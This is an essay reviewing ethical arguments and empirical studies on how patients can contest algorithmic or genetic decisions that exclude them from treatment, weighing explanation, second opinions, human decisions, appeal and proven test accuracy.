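None of this information shows patients whether the decision is right for them. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, think that is the more important question. They imagine a patient, Alice, who has advanced cancer and only months to live, and who wants to survive until her granddaughter is born in six months. Her doctor, Bob, thinks chemotherapy is the better option for her, but an algorithm recommends palliative care. The algorithm is designed to maximise quality-adjusted life-years, which are years of life weighted by how good the patient's health is. Nobody can say why it produced this result, but studies show that on average it leads to better outcomes than doctors' unaided judgement. Bob therefore recommends palliative care.

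Muralidharan and colleagues accept that the algorithm may be reliable, but object that Alice cannot tell whether its recommendation fits what she cares about. The algorithm may have predicted that chemotherapy would cause her severe pain, or that she would die before the birth anyway, and either prediction might change her mind. Or it may give no weight to the birth at all. If Bob simply follows the output, he may be imposing someone else's priorities on her, and if he ignores it, the tool is useless.

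Their standard is that a medical decision should fit the patient's values as well as the available options allow, and that the patient should be able to see why it does. To show that the second part matters, they imagine a doctor who has known a patient for 30 years, says "trust me", and correctly tells the patient which option is best. The patient has every reason to believe the doctor, but the doctor has still taken charge of a decision about the patient's body without giving the patient anything to think through.

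The algorithm could take the patient's preferences into account, as some of the leukaemia patients suggested to Grauman and colleagues. Muralidharan and colleagues think this helps but is not enough. A questionnaire long enough to capture everything that might matter would be impractical, and a short one would miss things like the birth of a grandchild. People's priorities can also change at the last moment.

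Patients also need more than an explanation of how the algorithm works. The European rule for lecanemab is completely transparent, because it simply excludes anyone with two copies of APOE4. But a patient who understands the rule still doesn't know how regulators weighed a roughly 3% chance of a serious event against the benefit the patient hoped for, or whether the patient would have weighed them the same way.

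Muralidharan and colleagues propose Justifiable AI, which does not exist yet. A second model, probably a large language model, would write one or more possible justifications for the output, making clear what a patient would have to value to accept it. In Alice's case, it might write that chemotherapy would add only six months of life and moderately reduce its quality. Bob would check the medical facts. Alice would reply that she wants those six months, and they would go ahead with chemotherapy.

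The justification only has to be a valid argument for the recommendation; it does not have to match how the algorithm reached it. This is fine for a discussion of values but dangerous when something has gone wrong. Suppose a laboratory mixes up two samples, and an algorithm excludes a patient because of somebody else's genes. The second model would write a sensible justification based on the wrong genotype, and the doctor would find that it agreed with the record, which contains the same error. To discover the mistake, the patient would need other information on Ploug and Holm's list, such as where the data came from and which inputs actually produced the result.

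Alice also gets her treatment only because Bob is free to prescribe it, whereas doctors applying the European label are not free to prescribe it to a patient with two copies of APOE4. And if a public plan turns down a drug to pay for other people's care, it may be unable to justify that decision in terms of this patient's values, because the reason has nothing to do with them. The plan can at most state the real reason honestly, so that the patient can at least argue about that reason.

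### Explanation, second opinion, human decision and appeal

People who say they want to challenge an algorithm may be asking for different things. In slides for a talk, Holm (2024) listed effective contestation, a second opinion and "human only" care as separate rights, in addition to a minimal right to know that AI was involved and what data it used.

An explanation tells the patient why a decision was made and may reveal a mistake, but it doesn't correct one. Nearly everything in Ploug and Holm's 2020 list is explanation, and this is the main weakness of their account. They describe effective contestation as contesting "through a demand for an adequate explanation", and say much less about who should then reconsider the decision, by what standard, or how soon. A patient could receive all 13 items, prove that the laboratory had tested the wrong sample, and still depend on the hospital's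 goodwill to have the decision reconsidered.

Ploug and Holm (2023), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, argue that the health system should have to arrange a second opinion for patients whose diagnosis or treatment plan involves AI. This would be an independent assessment by someone the first team has not influenced. Regulation can make AI safer, but some inaccuracy and bias will remain, and patients have a right to protect themselves against both. Other rights protect patients less well. For example, a patient who refuses AI altogether gives up its benefits and does nothing to correct its errors.

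They give three reasons for thinking that AI makes second opinions especially important. First, a doctor can explain a diagnosis with reasons suited to the patient, which an AI system cannot yet do on its own. Second, doctors tend to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong (automation bias), and may lose their own skills as they come to rely on it, so the patient's own doctor may not catch the system's mistakes. Third, a model that developers have fixed in place will give the same answer every time it receives the same data, so there is no point in asking it to reconsider, as a patient could ask a doctor to do.

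Ploug and Holm believe another AI system, rather than a doctor, could provide the second opinion, perhaps more cheaply, so long as it is substantially independent of the original system. They admit it is not yet clear what independence requires. For genetic exclusions, the data must be independent too. Two unrelated models will make the same mistake if both receive the genotype from a mislabelled tube, so a useful second opinion might have to begin with a new blood sample. It would also have to come from someone not bound by the same rule, because a second European memory clinic will follow the same lecanemab label and give the same answer.

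Ploug and Holm have defended a patient's right to insist on a human decision, in which a person makes the choice in place of the algorithm. *Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence?*, a 2020 reply to them, agrees that the right exists but bases it on individual autonomy and social pluralism, and would limit it in some circumstances. The right does little to help an excluded patient if the person who takes over must apply the same cut-off. It can also lead to a worse decision if the algorithm is more accurate than the doctor. Ploug and Holm accept this, and argue that patients should equally be able to choose a fully automated decision when it is likely to produce a better outcome.

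In an appeal, a patient asks somebody with authority over the decision to re-examine it and replace it if necessary. An appeal is the only one of the four that by definition includes the power to change the result, though that doesn't show how well appeals work in practice. The others can support an appeal. An explanation shows the patient what to dispute, and a second opinion may provide evidence.

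Ploug's more recent work puts less emphasis on contesting itself. In 2025 he was the lead author of a commentary that called for new patient rights. The Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient centred regulation to avoid discrimination* summarises the commentary and lists the rights to request an explanation, to give or withdraw consent, to seek a second opinion, and to refuse diagnosis or screening based on publicly available data without consent. It does not list a right to contest. This gap matters for a patient who has been refused a drug, because neither an explanation nor a second opinion obliges anyone to reverse the refusal, and withholding consent does not get the patient the drug.

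### Patients who cannot make the argument themselves

One objection is that most patients lack the expertise to contest a genetic prediction. The leukaemia patients readily admitted that they lacked it. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Between AI law and patient reality*, between 22% and 58% of EU citizens report difficulty understanding health information, and technical detail about an algorithm tends to overload them. Few could use a table of false negatives to challenge a prediction.

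Patients do not have to check a decision alone. Muralidharan and colleagues make the doctor mainly responsible for checking that it fits the medical evidence, and the patient for judging whether it fits their own values. Nobody is better qualified than the patient to make that judgment. Patients can also spot some factual errors without any training, such as a medicine on their record that they have never taken or a sample dated before their first visit.

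For the rest, a clinician or an advocate can act for the patient. A genetic counsellor could ask which variants the laboratory tested, and a specialist could ask how many of the excluded patients would have responded to treatment. A patient organisation is better placed than either to look for bias, because it hears from many people refused treatment under the same rule. Doctors already do some of this work, as when they negotiated with insurers over the cystic fibrosis drugs.

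The weak point in this reply is that the advocate may not be independent. Ploug and Holm assign staff of the organisation that uses the AI system to help patients, and those staff might have to tell a patient that their own employer had made a mistake. The doctor who applied the rule may be reluctant to argue against it, and one who believes the exclusion is correct would make a poor advocate. Patients would sometimes need help from outside the hospital, and somebody would have to pay for it. Without that help, the right would mostly benefit people like the American focus-group participants, many of whom had worked in healthcare and knew how to talk to hospital staff.

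## The case for relying on a proven test

Most of the items on Ploug and Holm's list are about how a decision was made. People who defend relying on a proven test think patients gain more from evidence that the test works. If a clinic can show that its test is wrong less often than its doctors would be, the patient has a good reason to accept the result, even if nobody can explain it. A patient who insists on an explanation may end up with a less accurate test.

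### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The argument starts from ordinary medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and psychiatrists still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Patients take both because experience and testing show that they help. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, similarly argue that doctors are responsible for how they use an MRI scanner, although many could not fully explain how it works.

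Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know most of the causes involved. Doctors know far fewer, and plausible explanations have often misled them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials proved them wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which researchers hoped would protect them. They developed more lung cancer than the comparison group, and more of them died.

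A doctor's reasoning can be just as hard to reconstruct, and another equally good doctor might decide differently. Researchers can at least run an algorithm on thousands of past cases and count its errors.

Defenders of this view want developers to test an algorithm on varied groups of patients and compare it with usual care in trials that measure patients' health. They want hospitals to use it only for the task it passed, and to keep checking it. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia shows why the limit on tasks matters. It ranked patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which kept more of them alive. The ranking was correct for patients receiving the usual care, but a hospital that used it to decide who needed intensive care would have turned away the asthma patients who depended on it. A genetic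 test can lead to the same mistake if it predicts how well patients will do rather than how much difference the drug will make.

Many pharmacogenetic rules would probably not meet this standard. According to Valz Gris and colleagues, the clinical evidence behind the guidelines comes mainly from research on how the body processes drugs and from monitoring drug levels, not from studies that changed patients' treatment and recorded the results. These rules have a good explanation but often lack the proof that the argument relies on to defend unexplained tests. A patient excluded under such a rule could therefore use the same argument against the clinic.

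### A process with a track record

Durán and Jongsma call their position computational reliabilism. It holds that people have good reason to believe a result if the process that produced it usually gives trustworthy results. They imagine a system called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses. Hospital staff do not have to follow the calculation, but they do need grounds for thinking that dose-AI is reliable.

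Developers can test whether a system is reliable by comparing its output with known solutions and experimental data, and by checking whether a result reflects something real or only a simplification in the model. Expert judgement and the record of successes and failures in building and running such systems also count as grounds for relying on one.

Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations can replace this evidence. Many explanation tools are themselves algorithms that produce a simplified picture of what the main algorithm did, such as a heat map. Somebody then has to show that the picture is accurate, and the second algorithm may be as hard to inspect as the first. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximate explanation can help clinicians understand a system and make more accurate decisions with it. Durán and Jongsma partly agree, since they accept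 that transparency can add to the evidence of reliability, but they deny that it is enough on its own.

The phrase "most of the time" does not help an excluded patient unless it comes with a number. About 92% of the hypothetical test's exclusions are correct if 400 of 1,000 patients would respond, but only 77% are correct if 700 would. A patient might reasonably accept a refusal in the first case and question it in the second. Durán and Jongsma recognise that reliability depends on the setting. Their example is Watson for Oncology, a system for recommending cancer treatments whose reliability differed between a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital.

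### Formulas against clinicians

Psychologists have spent decades testing whether the kind of gut feeling that the leukaemia patients valued in doctors improves on a formula. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared the two, and the formula did at least as well in every one. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, explain that a clinician thinks a case over informally, sometimes with colleagues, while a formula combines the data by a fixed procedure. By then there were 136 comparisons, and the formula almost always equalled or beat the clinician.

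The advantage of formulas over clinical judgment was fairly small. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and about equally well in most of the others. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covered 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners, also found formulas somewhat more accurate.

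These studies give a reason not to assume that a doctor's impression will improve on a validated score. They covered many kinds of prediction about health and behaviour, so they do not show that a particular genetic test predicts outcomes better than a particular oncologist.

Meehl allowed an exception, now known as the broken-leg case. A formula might predict that a man who goes to the cinema every Friday will go tonight, but anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula. The same could apply to a patient who has already done well on a closely related drug, or who takes another medicine that the algorithm leaves out. The danger is that doctors will make exceptions just because they feel sorry for their patients.

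### What an override costs

It is possible to work out how decisive a missed fact has to be. In the clinic where 400 of 1,000 patients would respond, the odds that an excluded patient would benefit are 40 to 480, or 1 to 12. A new fact changes them as follows:

$$\text{new odds} = \frac{1}{12} \times \frac{\text{how common the fact is among excluded responders}}{\text{how common it is among excluded non-responders}}$$

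If the fact is three times as common among responders as among non-responders, the odds of benefit become 1 to 4, or a 20% chance. If it is 12 times as common, the chance rises to 50%. An excluded patient would need a fact 36 times as common among responders to match the 75% chance of the average patient who is offered the drug.

A patient with a low threshold for treatment may need only modest evidence. Someone who would take the drug for a 20% chance could reasonably ask for it after learning a fact of the 3-to-1 kind. But a fact equally common in both groups leaves the chance at 1 in 13, however important it feels to the patient or doctor.

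If the doctors in this clinic override half of the exclusions, and their hunches are no better than chance, another 260 patients get the drug. It helps 20 of them but not the other 240. If the drug also seriously harms 5% of the people who take it, it harms 13 of these patients, including 12 it doesn't help.

Whether this much harm is acceptable depends on how much the drug helps. Thirteen serious injuries are hard to justify if the 20 responders get slightly milder symptoms for a few months, but many people would accept them if the drug saves the responders' lives. In that case, the clinic should lower its cut-off for everyone rather than let doctors override the test. If the test produces a score that tracks the chance of response, a lower cut-off would first add the patients most likely to respond, while overrides based on hunches would favour patients with more sympathetic doctors.

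### What trials have shown

The numbers in that example depend on the test being good. The PREPARE trial, published in 2023, examined what happened when doctors in seven European countries used a real one, a 12-gene panel. The researchers randomised clusters of patients, rather than individuals, to genetic guidance or standard care, and later switched each cluster to the other approach. Everybody knew which approach was in use. Of the 6,944 patients, 3,342 received treatment guided by their genes and 3,602 standard care.

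Valz Gris and colleagues report that, among the 1,558 patients with a genetic result that mattered for the drug under study, 21.0% of those with guided treatment had an adverse drug reaction, compared with 27.7% in standard care. Richards-Brown, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Patient and clinician perspectives on pharmacogenetic testing for antipsychotics*, cite the trial as showing a 30% reduction. That matches the fall in the odds of a reaction, but the risk fell by about a quarter. If the testing caused the whole difference, doctors would need to guide treatment for about 15 such patients to prevent one from having a reaction.

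PREPARE is fairly good evidence that introducing the testing programme helped patients, but weaker evidence that knowing their genes was the reason. Across all the patients analysed, 21.5% had a reaction with guided treatment and 28.6% without it. Among the patients whose genes gave no reason to change the drug they were prescribed (all but 1,558), the rates were about 22% and 29%. These patients seem to have benefited as much as the other 1,558, which genetic information about that drug cannot easily explain. Doctors who knew about the testing may have taken more care, or patients who knew may have reported fewer side effects. Some patients may also have had results that mattered for another drug they took later.

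The benefits of testing also vary between drugs. Richards-Brown and colleagues describe a trial in 210 Chinese men with schizophrenia, where symptom scores improved more with an 11-gene panel than with usual care (74.2% against 64.9%). In a Danish trial, testing for variants in one or two genes was no better than structured clinical monitoring at keeping patients on an effective antipsychotic they could tolerate, so careful follow-up may sometimes achieve as much as a genetic test.

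PREPARE also wasn't designed to show that a test can safely deny people treatment. Pharmacogenetic guidelines mostly recommend another dose or another drug, so a patient with an unfavourable result usually still gets treated. To test whether treatment can be safely withheld, researchers have to randomise the people who would be refused it. TAILORx, a breast cancer trial published in 2018, randomised women with a middling score on a 21-gene tumour test to hormone therapy with or without chemotherapy. Overall, those who didn't have chemotherapy did about as well as those who did, though some women aged 50 or younger appeared to benefit from it.

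By this standard, a defender of proven tests should support the European exclusion for lecanemab much more readily than the old exclusion for cystic fibrosis drugs. The main lecanemab trial included patients with two copies of APOE4, though too few to determine how much they benefited, whereas regulators had little clinical data on rare cystic fibrosis variants.

### Whether people want the test

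Many patients also want proof that a system works. *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, an interview study, asked prospective users about an AI tool for ruling out heart disease. Fourteen of the 20 patients and ten of the 11 health professionals said the tool had to be valid for them to trust its result. Eight patients said they would trust the tool if their doctor did, and two wanted a patient organisation to oversee it.

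A Dutch study, *Implementation of a preemptive pharmacogenetic passport* (Westervoorde, Niebuur and colleagues, 2026), invited 4,344 members of a long-running population study to take part. It offered participants a phone app, the passport, that told them how their own genes were likely to affect their response to a range of medicines. Of the 1,178 people who completed the first questionnaire, 995 (84.5%) accepted the passport, but those 995 were only 22.9% of everyone invited.

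Neither percentage measures support in the general population. Most people who did not take the passport never answered the questionnaire, and they may have been busy or uninterested in surveys rather than opposed to testing. But people who liked the idea were probably more likely to reply, and everyone invited had already agreed to genetic research. Acceptance among respondents rose with education, from 75.2% in the lowest group to 89.7% in the highest.

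The most common reason for wanting the passport, chosen by 73.6%, was the reassurance of knowing whether certain medicines might not work for them. Many people evidently find it useful to be told that a medicine may not work. Attitudes became slightly less positive after the passport arrived. Those who became less positive worried mainly about data security, anxiety over the results, and misuse of the results by insurers or others, including to identify costly patients.

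People who have used such a test in their own care also tend to approve of it. Richards-Brown and colleagues surveyed 22 British patients who had discussed their results with a clinician as part of treatment for psychosis, and interviewed 11 clinicians. Both groups were generally positive, but the clinicians considered the test only one of several things to weigh when choosing a drug. As in the Dutch study, the test informed prescribing rather than deciding whether someone could have treatment at all, so this approval does not show how people would react if a test result denied them the only drug available.

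### What a good record leaves open

Validation cannot show whether a 1 in 13 chance of benefit is worth taking, because that depends on what the patient values.

Durán and Jongsma agree that a reliable result does not determine what a doctor should do. They imagine an algorithm that correctly detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Two doctors trust the algorithm, but one gives antibiotics at once to be safe, while the other waits for symptoms, also to be safe, because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) found some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still saw reasons for fear, starting with this gap between having good reason to believe a result and having good reason to act on it.

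Durán and Jongsma argue that a lack of choice, rather than an algorithm nobody can explain, threatens patients' autonomy. They suggest that a system should rank several suitable treatments, with their risks and side effects, so that doctor and patient can discuss them. This would help many patients, but not someone whose only effective option is the one the rule removes.

A proven test can also break, and a clinic may not notice from its own results. In the hypothetical clinic, staff normally offer the drug to 480 patients, and 360 (75%) respond. After the faulty batch of chemicals lowers everyone's score, they offer it to 340 patients, and 280 (82%) respond. The drug now seems to work better, and nobody sees the additional responders whom the test excludes. Staff might notice that they were offering the drug to fewer people, but only if someone was keeping count. A high response rate among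 treated patients is therefore poor evidence that the test still excludes the right people.

Checking the inputs gives a clinic another chance to catch a fault. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, say that doctors should at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and understand the quality of the data behind it. Before issuing any passports, the Dutch researchers (Westervoorde and colleagues) checked samples from 36,373 people that had already passed standard quality control. To avoid giving someone another person's results, they compared each person's recorded characteristics with those predicted from their DNA and set a strict threshold for a match, which left only 5,765 people. Most of the excluded samples were probably labelled correctly, but the researchers would not return results on that assumption.

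## What patients reject: the machine, the missing reason or the refusal

Suppose a clinic tells a patient that a computer model has ruled out the drug she hoped to take. She might object because a machine made the decision, because nobody can tell her why, or because she isn't getting the drug. Each complaint needs a different remedy. Having a doctor decide would resolve the complaint about the machine, even if the doctor applied the same cut-off. An explanation would give her the reason without changing the result. But if she mainly wants the drug, neither will satisfy her, and she would probably have been just as unhappy with a doctor who turned her down.

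Researchers struggle to tell from interviews whether patients object to the algorithm, the missing reason or the refusal, because a patient who imagines an unexplained refusal by an algorithm imagines all three at once. They can separate these objections in surveys and experiments if they change only one of the three features at a time.

### One decision under two names

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator is a device that doctors place in the chest to shock the heart out of a dangerous rhythm. Under European guidelines, doctors offer it preventively after a heart attack, mainly to patients whose left ventricle pumps out less than 35% of its blood with each beat. But only a minority of those who get the device ever receive an appropriate shock from it, and many sudden cardiac deaths occur in people who did not qualify.

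A European project called PROFID is reassessing who needs the device, and its ethics team wanted to know how patients would feel about a prediction model helping to choose. *Patients’ Perspectives on Applications of AI and Personalized Medicine* (Lindinger, Schiermeier and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 470 people with serious heart disease, nearly all in Germany, the UK or the Netherlands. Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Among the 355 people in the comparison, support for delegating the decision averaged 3.13 when the questionnaire referred to "personalised risk prediction" and 2.18 when it referred to "AI". The average gap between a person's two ratings was about as big as the standard deviation of those gaps (Cohen's *d* = 1.01), which researchers conventionally call a large effect.

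The two terms overlap a lot, since developers can build a risk prediction model with AI. Lindinger and colleagues suggest that risk prediction sounds more familiar and more closely tied to individual care, while "AI" makes people think of opaque systems and a loss of human control. That is plausible, but the survey did not isolate the effect of the wording. Each term had its own explanatory video, and the section on risk prediction came first. The same people also rated both, so some may have used their second set of answers to draw a contrast. A better test would give everyone the same description of one model and randomise only its name.

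The average of 3.13 is also barely above the neutral midpoint, so it does not show clear support. Some statements proposed that a model "should make the decision", and others that doctors should "base their decision" on it. Doctors already base this decision on a number, so a patient could agree with the second kind of statement without wanting a model to decide.

Participants were fairly comfortable with AI when it would only help the doctor, and the tool's name mattered much less. On a separate scale of support for using the tools in medical decisions, risk prediction scored between 4.10 and 4.33 in the three main countries and AI between 3.76 and 4.08. The gap within each country was about 0.3 points, a third of the gap for delegating decisions.

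Lindinger and colleagues recruited online through patient associations, self-help groups and Facebook groups, and think their sample was probably more comfortable with technology than most patients. This could have raised the average ratings of both tools. It is less likely to explain the gap between them, because each participant rated both, but the gap might be bigger or smaller among people who know less about AI.

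Patients would probably accept an exclusion more readily if the hospital called its model a risk score. But the name is a bad reason to trust the model, since changing it would not prevent any false exclusions. Similarly, the European lecanemab rule may escape the suspicion that a computer model applying the same cut-off would attract, because nobody calls the rule AI.

### The fear of being overlooked

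One explanation for distrust of medical AI is uniqueness neglect, the concern that an algorithm is worse than a human doctor at accounting for a patient's particular circumstances and needs. Longoni and colleagues proposed that this concern is part of why people prefer human doctors.

In *Human-AI Interaction in Kidney Transplant Decision Support Systems*, Sassi, Eickmann and colleagues (2026) report 36 interviews with German kidney transplant patients, often joined by a partner or another support person, about a model that estimates the risk of losing the transplanted kidney within 360 days. In 28 interviews, participants feared that treatment would become less personal. In 30, they trusted the doctor more than the model for final decisions. The other six were mixed, and nobody trusted the model more. Yet participants in only five interviews were rather pessimistic about AI in healthcare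 overall. The interviews concerned follow-up care, so participants were not considering a model that would refuse them treatment.

An experiment can show whether the machine actually causes the worry. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, randomly assigned 489 people in Germany to read about eye doctors who worked in one of three ways. Some doctors used no AI. Others used software that highlighted features on an image of the retina, or software that also suggested a diagnosis. The doctor always made the final decision. Participants imagined being the patient in four different consultations and rated each on a scale from 1 to 7:

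| | Trust in the medical decisions | Belief that the provider neglects the patient's uniqueness | Willingness to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.28 | 2.96 | 5.55 |
| AI highlights features | 5.37 | 2.93 | 5.62 |
| AI also suggests a diagnosis | 5.00 | 3.24 | 5.42 |

Software that only highlighted features did not detectably lower trust. Software that suggested a diagnosis lowered trust and made participants feel more overlooked, but the differences were less than half a point, and willingness to follow the advice did not change significantly. Participants also worried somewhat about being overlooked by a doctor working alone (2.96), and the diagnostic software raised that score by only 0.28. The increase was no longer statistically significant when Schaffernak and colleagues included participants who had misidentified what the AI did.

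Several participants said they wanted the doctor to form an opinion before looking at the AI's suggestion. The team tested this in a second experiment with 570 people. When the doctor looked at the images and the AI output together, diagnostic software lowered trust by 0.64 points compared with software that highlighted features. When the doctor assessed the images independently first, the difference shrank to about 0.18 and was no longer significant. The feeling of being overlooked followed the same pattern. These participants seem to have cared more about whether the doctor was still thinking independently than about whether a machine was involved.

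Most participants in both experiments were university students, with an average age of about 25, who may react differently from a 70-year-old with a real diagnosis. In *The Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Patient-Physician Trust*, Zondag, Rozestraten and colleagues tested an older group in 2019. They invited the 860 members of a patient panel at a hospital in Utrecht, and 398 took part, with an average age of around 60. Each read about either a newborn who might have sepsis or an adult with rheumatoid arthritis. The doctor recommended treatment with or without the help of an AI system, and participants rated the doctor's competence, integrity and benevolence.

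Overall, the system made no statistically significant difference to any of these ratings. Among the 94 women who read the sepsis case, however, the doctor's median scores were lower with the system than without it, both for competence (5.4 versus 6.0) and for integrity (5.8 versus 6.5). The men showed no such difference. Zondag and colleagues looked for differences by sex, age, education and two kinds of general trust, so this result could easily be chance, and someone would need to replicate it before a hospital relied on it.

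In these experiments, trust fell only a little, or not at all, when a machine advised the doctor. Schaffernak and colleagues report mixed results from earlier experiments, and they list Longoni's work among the studies in which people accepted a doctor with AI support about as readily as a doctor alone. This should reassure a clinic that uses a genetic prediction as one piece of evidence, but less so a clinic that must follow the prediction, because none of the doctors in these experiments had to follow the software.

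Genetic testing also makes it harder to follow the advice that the doctor should assess the patient first. A doctor can examine an image of the retina before the software does, but cannot tell how many copies of APOE4 a patient carries without a test. The doctor could still review everything else beforehand, such as the patient's other medicines and earlier responses to related drugs, and write down a provisional view. If the result then conflicted with that view, the doctor and patient could at least discuss the difference.

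Uniqueness neglect is the belief that machines overlook what is different about each patient. The lecanemab rule also overlooks these differences, though doctors apply it by hand. A patient who blames a computer for treating them as a number may therefore have a valid complaint about the rule but be mistaken about the computer's role.

### How much accuracy an explanation is worth

The COMFORT study (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025, *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries during 2023. Most (57.6%) felt positive about AI in medicine, but only 41.8% trusted it to give accurate information about how they would respond to treatment, the lowest figure for any of the questions about trust. Many genetic exclusions from treatment depend on this kind of prediction.

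Of those who answered, 70.2% preferred AI that can be explained, and 72.9% preferred decisions led by a doctor, even if accuracy was slightly lower. The survey was large but did not use a random sample. Hospital staff handed out the forms or left them in waiting rooms, and about half came from radiology departments.

Ploug and Holm, who proposed the 13 items that patients might need to contest a decision, also helped to survey 1,027 Danish adults for *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021). Respondents made a series of choices, each between three AI systems described by six attributes, with an option to reject them all. Conjoint analysis uses many such choices to estimate how much each attribute matters. Whether the doctor or the system was responsible for the decision mattered most, with 46.8%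 of the total weight. Explanation had 27.3%, testing for discrimination 14.8%, and performance only 6.6%.

It would be easy to conclude that Danes hardly care whether medical AI works. But an attribute's weight depends on the range of options that people see. The analysis gives every option a score, and the weight is roughly

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{best score} - \text{worst score}}{\text{sum of these gaps across all six attributes}}$$

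Scores for explanation ranged from −0.84 for no explanation to 1.11 for one as good as a doctor's, while scores for performance ranged only from −0.32 to 0.27. The worst system on offer performed as well as a doctor and the best performed significantly better, so people had no chance to reject a system that was worse than a doctor.

Suppose the choices had included a system that performed worse than a doctor, and people had disliked it as much as they disliked making the system responsible for the decision (a score of −1.90). By a rough calculation from the average scores, performance would then have about 23% of the weight and explanation about 20%. Using −1.90 for such a system is a guess, but Ploug and colleagues agree that including worse systems would probably have changed the result. They found that once a system is at least as good as a doctor, people would rather have an explanation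 than a further improvement.

Two citizens' juries in England reached the opposite verdict. A citizens' jury brings together ordinary people to hear expert witnesses, discuss a question of policy and vote. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report on juries of 18 people each, which met for five days in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. The jurors chose between three automated systems:

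- a system that was less accurate than a human expert but could fully explain its decisions
- a system that was as accurate as an expert and could partly explain them
- a system that was more accurate than an expert but could give no explanation

Of the 36 jurors, 31 (86%) chose the most accurate system for diagnosing strokes, and 33 (92%) chose it for matching donated kidneys to patients. None chose the fully explained system for strokes, and one chose it for kidneys.

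These results fit together better than they seem to, because an explanation had a different price in each study:

| | What people gave up for an explanation | What they preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Busch and colleagues | A slight loss of accuracy | Explanation (70.2%) |
| Ploug and colleagues | Part of the system's advantage over a doctor | Explanation, with about four times the weight of performance |
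| van der Veer and colleagues, healthcare scenarios | All of the system's advantage over an expert, and for a full explanation more than that | Accuracy (86% and 92%) |

In the hypothetical clinic with 1,000 patients, the test wrongly excludes 40 of the 400 people who would respond. If the clinic switched to a test it could explain, but which identified 88% of responders instead of 90%, it would wrongly exclude 48 people. Many patients might think an explanation for everybody was worth the eight extra exclusions. If the explainable test identified only 70%, it would wrongly exclude 120 people, and the same patients could reasonably change their minds.

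A patient who asks for an explanation and a patient who prefers the more accurate test may have the same values. A hospital cannot tell which test they would choose until it tells them how many more people the explainable one would wrongly exclude. As van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge, a simple model can sometimes predict as well as a complex one, and then patients can have an explanation without losing accuracy.

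Differences in method probably contributed too. A patient filling in a form in a waiting room may have thought about the question for a few seconds, while the jurors had days of evidence and argument. Before the juries met, 23 of the 36 jurors said they were not very or not at all comfortable with fully automating more decisions as systems became more accurate. Most of them must have voted for the unexplained system in the healthcare scenarios. Either they changed their minds, or their general unease about automation did not extend to these medical decisions. The jurors were also a small group who had applied for a paid week of discussion, although they roughly matched the English population in age, sex and education.

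### What the explanation is for

Among the heart patients, those who most wanted to know whether and how doctors used an algorithm also tended to be more positive about it, after Lindinger and colleagues adjusted for age, education, general attitudes to technology and several other factors. This suggests that the demand for transparency is not simply distrust, although part of the association could arise because some people agree with most statements on a questionnaire.

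The jurors cared about explanations when somebody could use them. In two scenarios outside medicine, only 25% chose the unexplained system for recruiting staff and 22% for criminal justice. A rejected job applicant who knows the reason can work on their weaknesses. In the stroke scenario, by contrast, one juror said that most patients don't ask how the doctor reached the diagnosis.

By this standard, an explanation is less useful to a patient with two copies of APOE4, who cannot change their genotype, than to one with a rare cystic fibrosis variant, who can ask for a test on their own cells. An explanation that revealed a mistake could help either patient.

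One juror thought an explanation of a kidney decision was "only relevant for cases that go wrong". But a patient cannot tell a false exclusion from a correct one, so a hospital that explained only the cases that had visibly gone wrong would never explain a false exclusion.

### Who is responsible

The strongest preference in the Danish survey was that a doctor be responsible for the decision, and large majorities in the hospital survey and the kidney interviews also favored doctors. This is only partly an objection to machines. The Danish respondents could have rejected every AI system they saw, but their answers suggest they would accept AI for diagnosis and treatment planning if a doctor remained responsible and the system met their other conditions.

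"Responsible" could mean that a doctor makes the decision, answers for it if it goes wrong, or simply signs the form. The jurors worried about the second meaning, and some asked who would be to blame if an unexplained system made a fatal mistake. Ploug and colleagues did not ask respondents to distinguish between these meanings.

The difference matters to a patient who is excluded from treatment. A hospital could appear to give the public what it wants by announcing that a doctor is responsible for every decision, even where a drug label such as lecanemab's leaves the doctor no choice. People's preference for a responsible doctor is good evidence that they object to solely automated decisions, but weaker evidence that they would be content with a doctor who has no power to approve treatment.

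### When the answer is no

The jurors who discussed kidneys mostly imagined getting one. They felt that patients mainly needed to know they had been matched, and that the reason was secondary. As the Coventry jury put it, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". But donated kidneys are scarce, and a system that gives one to the best match passes over other people on the waiting list, who might want to know why they weren't chosen.

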